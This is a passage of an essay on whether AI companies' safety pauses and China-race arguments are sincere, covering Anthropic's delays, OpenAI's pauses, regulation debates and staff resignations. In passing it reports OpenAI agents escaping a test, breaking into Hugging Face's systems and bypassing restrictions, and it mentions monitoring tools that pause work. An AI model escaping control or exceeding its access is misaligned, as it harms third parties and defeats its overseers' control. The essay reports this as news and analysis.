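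METR has no legal right to be inside Anthropic, unlike the bank examiners Amodei gave as his precedent, who can see figures without the bank blacking them out. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access hasn't been fully kept. Even so, Anthropic let in people who then published a finding that worried the public, and a company that only wanted to look open could have chosen less critical reviewers.

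The second was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model from November to January or later. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said it would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times reported that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of motive than a pause after an accident. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from Freedom Bunker, a partisan website that reproduces much of the essay, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of the six to twelve months by which he thinks America leads China.

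The writer at Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. He also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off the training by more than a month, and had listed safety measures among the risks to revenue. He takes this as a sign that Amodei was advertising an old decision. The disclosure could equally count in Amodei's favour, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties (as the writer allows), and a company has no reason to warn investors about a cost it doesn't bear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

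The third was a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic won't use that model in research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compared such a wait to a control rod in a reactor and asked Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

In the scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, and calculated that the rule would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He called this estimate generous because it assumed that all progress would stop during the wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 25 per cent faster, two weeks without it loses the company three and a half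 days of work at the old pace, or 21 days over six generations. The loss grows as the models improve, so if a new model made research three times as fast, the same two weeks would lose 28 days.

Häggström's main objection is that Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is about right but won't wait that long unless his competitors have to. Anthropic gave up about as much as it could without losing its place. This is some evidence that it holds the safety reason sincerely, and fairly strong evidence that it stops acting on that reason when the lead is at stake.

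### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has interrupted its work more often than Anthropic, but usually after something had gone wrong. In July 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It added tools that alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in time, Fortune (2026) reported. In late September, after more agents had bypassed their restrictions, it paused training and much other work on its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported.

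A company with no interest in setting an example would probably have done much of this. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, senators were asking questions, and customers might have left, so the conduct test can't show which motives it acted on. Shelving a nearly finished product is costly, which shows that OpenAI takes some risks seriously. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so the cost was perhaps only a few weeks of sales.

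On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how its pretraining was progressing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). He also called for "common limits" that companies could pass only as they came to understand their models better. The figures were for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Laboratories guard these numbers closely because they help competitors judge how far ahead a company is. OpenAI published them without an accident forcing it to, and without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh, who had worked for its main competitor, called this "a true olive branch", but added that OpenAI may think a limit based on perplexity would suit it.

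OpenAI also once set itself an unusually clear condition for leaving the race. In its 2018 charter, it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. In autumn 2026 Altman publicly agreed with the head of a competitor that was at least level with OpenAI and said it put safety first, but the two companies kept competing. OpenAI could say that the condition hasn't been met, because it never specified who would decide.

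### "Regulatory capture"

Some critics think the talk of safety is a business strategy aimed at regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a plan for testing models before release as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that if rules are written for laboratories that can afford large legal teams, those laboratories will write the rules and shut out small firms.

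Anthropic replies that it has tried to keep small companies out of the rules. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, the California and New York laws that Amodei cites as models apply their main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost. Even if it does, a company that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would have to comply, so the threshold addresses the complaint about small firms better than the complaint about the club.

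The details of Amodei's proposal are better evidence against the charge. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single federal rule and protection from lawsuits. Amodei also asked for a waiting period on models that go significantly beyond existing ones, which would first affect whoever is ahead.

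Sacks, a technology investor, opposed the testing plan partly because "China's gonna win if we do this". He was using the rival threat to argue against regulation, and he needs to show that his reason isn't an excuse as much as Amodei does. The critics can have a point even if Anthropic is sincere. Zarkesh thinks the company's leaders are sincere, but doubts that they could bring themselves to support a rule that made them lose their position. He says there will be "perfectly reasonable arguments" against any particular rule.

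### A lead to spend on caution

The one reason that clearly came after the China rationale also depends on it, because it requires a lead over a rival. Anyone who accepts this reason should treat good news about China as a chance to slow down.

In autumn 2026 people who worry about AI argued over a version of this plan that didn't mention China much. Some had urged laboratory staff to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander opposed making that the main demand, though he still supported a worldwide pause. He wanted to keep open what he called Plan C, in which the companies that care about alignment would get as far ahead as they could. Just before AI became dangerous, they would stop, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies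 caught up.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought this was the nationalist plan in politer language. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that both plans rest on the argument that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should hurry. He prefers methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, and racing works equally well for both.

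Buterin's objection is partly practical. Suppose three laboratories each believe they are the careful one, and all are 24 months from a dangerous model. If each speeds up by 20 per cent to build a lead, they all reach it after 20 months, with no lead and four months less to prepare. Plan C works only if the careful companies can build a lead, and so far the others have mostly kept up.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) described an option between Plan C and walking out. One company stops its frontier training on terms it defines for itself, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. It would lose some of its lead and find out whether the others were waiting for someone to go first. Promises to pause if others do sound easier, but Irving noted that a company has to act on them when the evidence about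 its rivals is ambiguous, and companies seldom do. Tech Trenches had earlier said in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that Anthropic would never have to keep a conditional promise it made in June.

### People who left and people who spoke up

Employees were asking for a slower pace before their chief executives did. Amodei's September essay took its main phrase from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that staff at AI companies had published in July, and linked to it. Signing such a letter lets employees object without giving up their jobs. It also fits the belief that stopping works only if everybody stops, so the signers may be acting in good faith, though signing doesn't prove it.

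Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger, but that he believed the company was trying its best. Other people who had stayed also agreed with Coxon in public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Nolan saw this as the difference from earlier resignations. On the same day, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, soon called for transparency and independent safeguards, as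 The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reported.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the facts, but Coxon concluded that he should leave and Hubinger that he should stay. Coxon did pretraining, which makes models more capable. Hubinger works on alignment, so his argument for staying favors the work he already does. Coxon later pledged to donate his shares, so it is hard to say that he left for money. Hubinger admitted that his company has no plan, which loyal employees usually avoid saying.

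By late November the argument had spread, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their next models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all, according to more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios for Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some thought the problem of control could be solved, and others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a dispute between worried workers and managers who want to keep their place in the race. That is probably too simple, since Clark is an executive and Amodei had called for slowing down.

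People who want training to stop but keep working at the laboratories resemble Rotblat's colleagues who agreed that the bomb project had lost its purpose. They have fewer excuses, because they don't risk conscription and can follow the news. They also have more money at stake. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company's flotation in November made nearly all of its 5,300 employees millionaires. It also quotes a former employee saying that many there think it "responsible" for the firm to gain more power.

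All of these people chose to speak or were found by reporters, so their accounts don't show how many of their silent colleagues stay for the benefits, the standards, the salary or the interest of the work. Zarkesh's account is useful because he examined his own reasoning. He had doubts while at Anthropic, but he saw how far he had been reasoning towards the answer he wanted only after he had left and talked to hundreds of people outside. He also gives the company a great deal of credit for its evaluators and its delay, which someone only justifying his own departure might have left out.

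### An engineer who joined because of China

Suppose an engineer called Ruth joined an American AI company in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's model came out, to work on making pretraining more efficient. She took the job because she believed the Chinese state was secretly rushing to build AGI. By December 2026 she doubts this, and her colleagues give her other reasons to stay.

She first asks which part of her old reason has failed. She still thinks that Chinese companies are less than a year behind and that America shouldn't fall behind them. But her company is already ahead, and her work is meant to make it faster, so those beliefs don't justify her daily work.

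Then she finds the letter she wrote when she applied. She wrote about China in the first paragraph and medical research in one line near the end, but nothing about safety standards. So she didn't make up the medical reason this month, although it wasn't why she joined. The reason about standards is new to her and needs more checking, though it may still be good.

For the fresh-start test, Ruth imagines a stranger with her skills, flat and half-finished code, but none of her shares. A stranger who cared about medicine would ask to work on biology, and one who cared about standards would want a job in security or alignment, or one helping the outside evaluators. The best argument for taking Ruth's own job is that the company must lead for others to copy its standards. She reckons her work might bring the next model forward by a week, but she doubts that would do much for anybody's standards,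 especially when every competitor will try to catch up.

She looks at her conduct. She has had doubts since October, and her only change has been to read more about alignment in the evenings.

Next she tries to write down what would make her give up the reason about standards. Her first attempt is "if the company stops taking safety seriously", which she crosses out because she would be the judge of that. Her second is "if the evaluators ask for something important and the company refuses". Then she remembers that her company blacked out part of the evaluators' last report. She notices she wants to say this doesn't count. Perhaps it doesn't, since the company may have had a real secret to protect, but she wouldn't have been so understanding about a competitor.

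She has been putting off the interest test. If she stays, shares worth $900,000 will become hers over the next two years. She asks herself what she would do if they were hers either way, and is surprised to feel relieved at the idea of leaving pretraining. Because she doesn't trust the feeling, she asks her old university supervisor, who knows the field and has no shares in it. He thinks the argument about standards is sound but can't see what it has to do with her job.

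So Ruth asks to move to the team that protects the company's models from theft. Someone who had joined that team because of China might go through the same tests and stay, since the new reason would support the work he was already doing, but Ruth has to change her work. She writes a note saying that she will leave if she is still working on pretraining on 1 March, or if the company starts its next training run before its security team says it is ready. She gives her supervisor a copy and asks him to ring her on 1 March.
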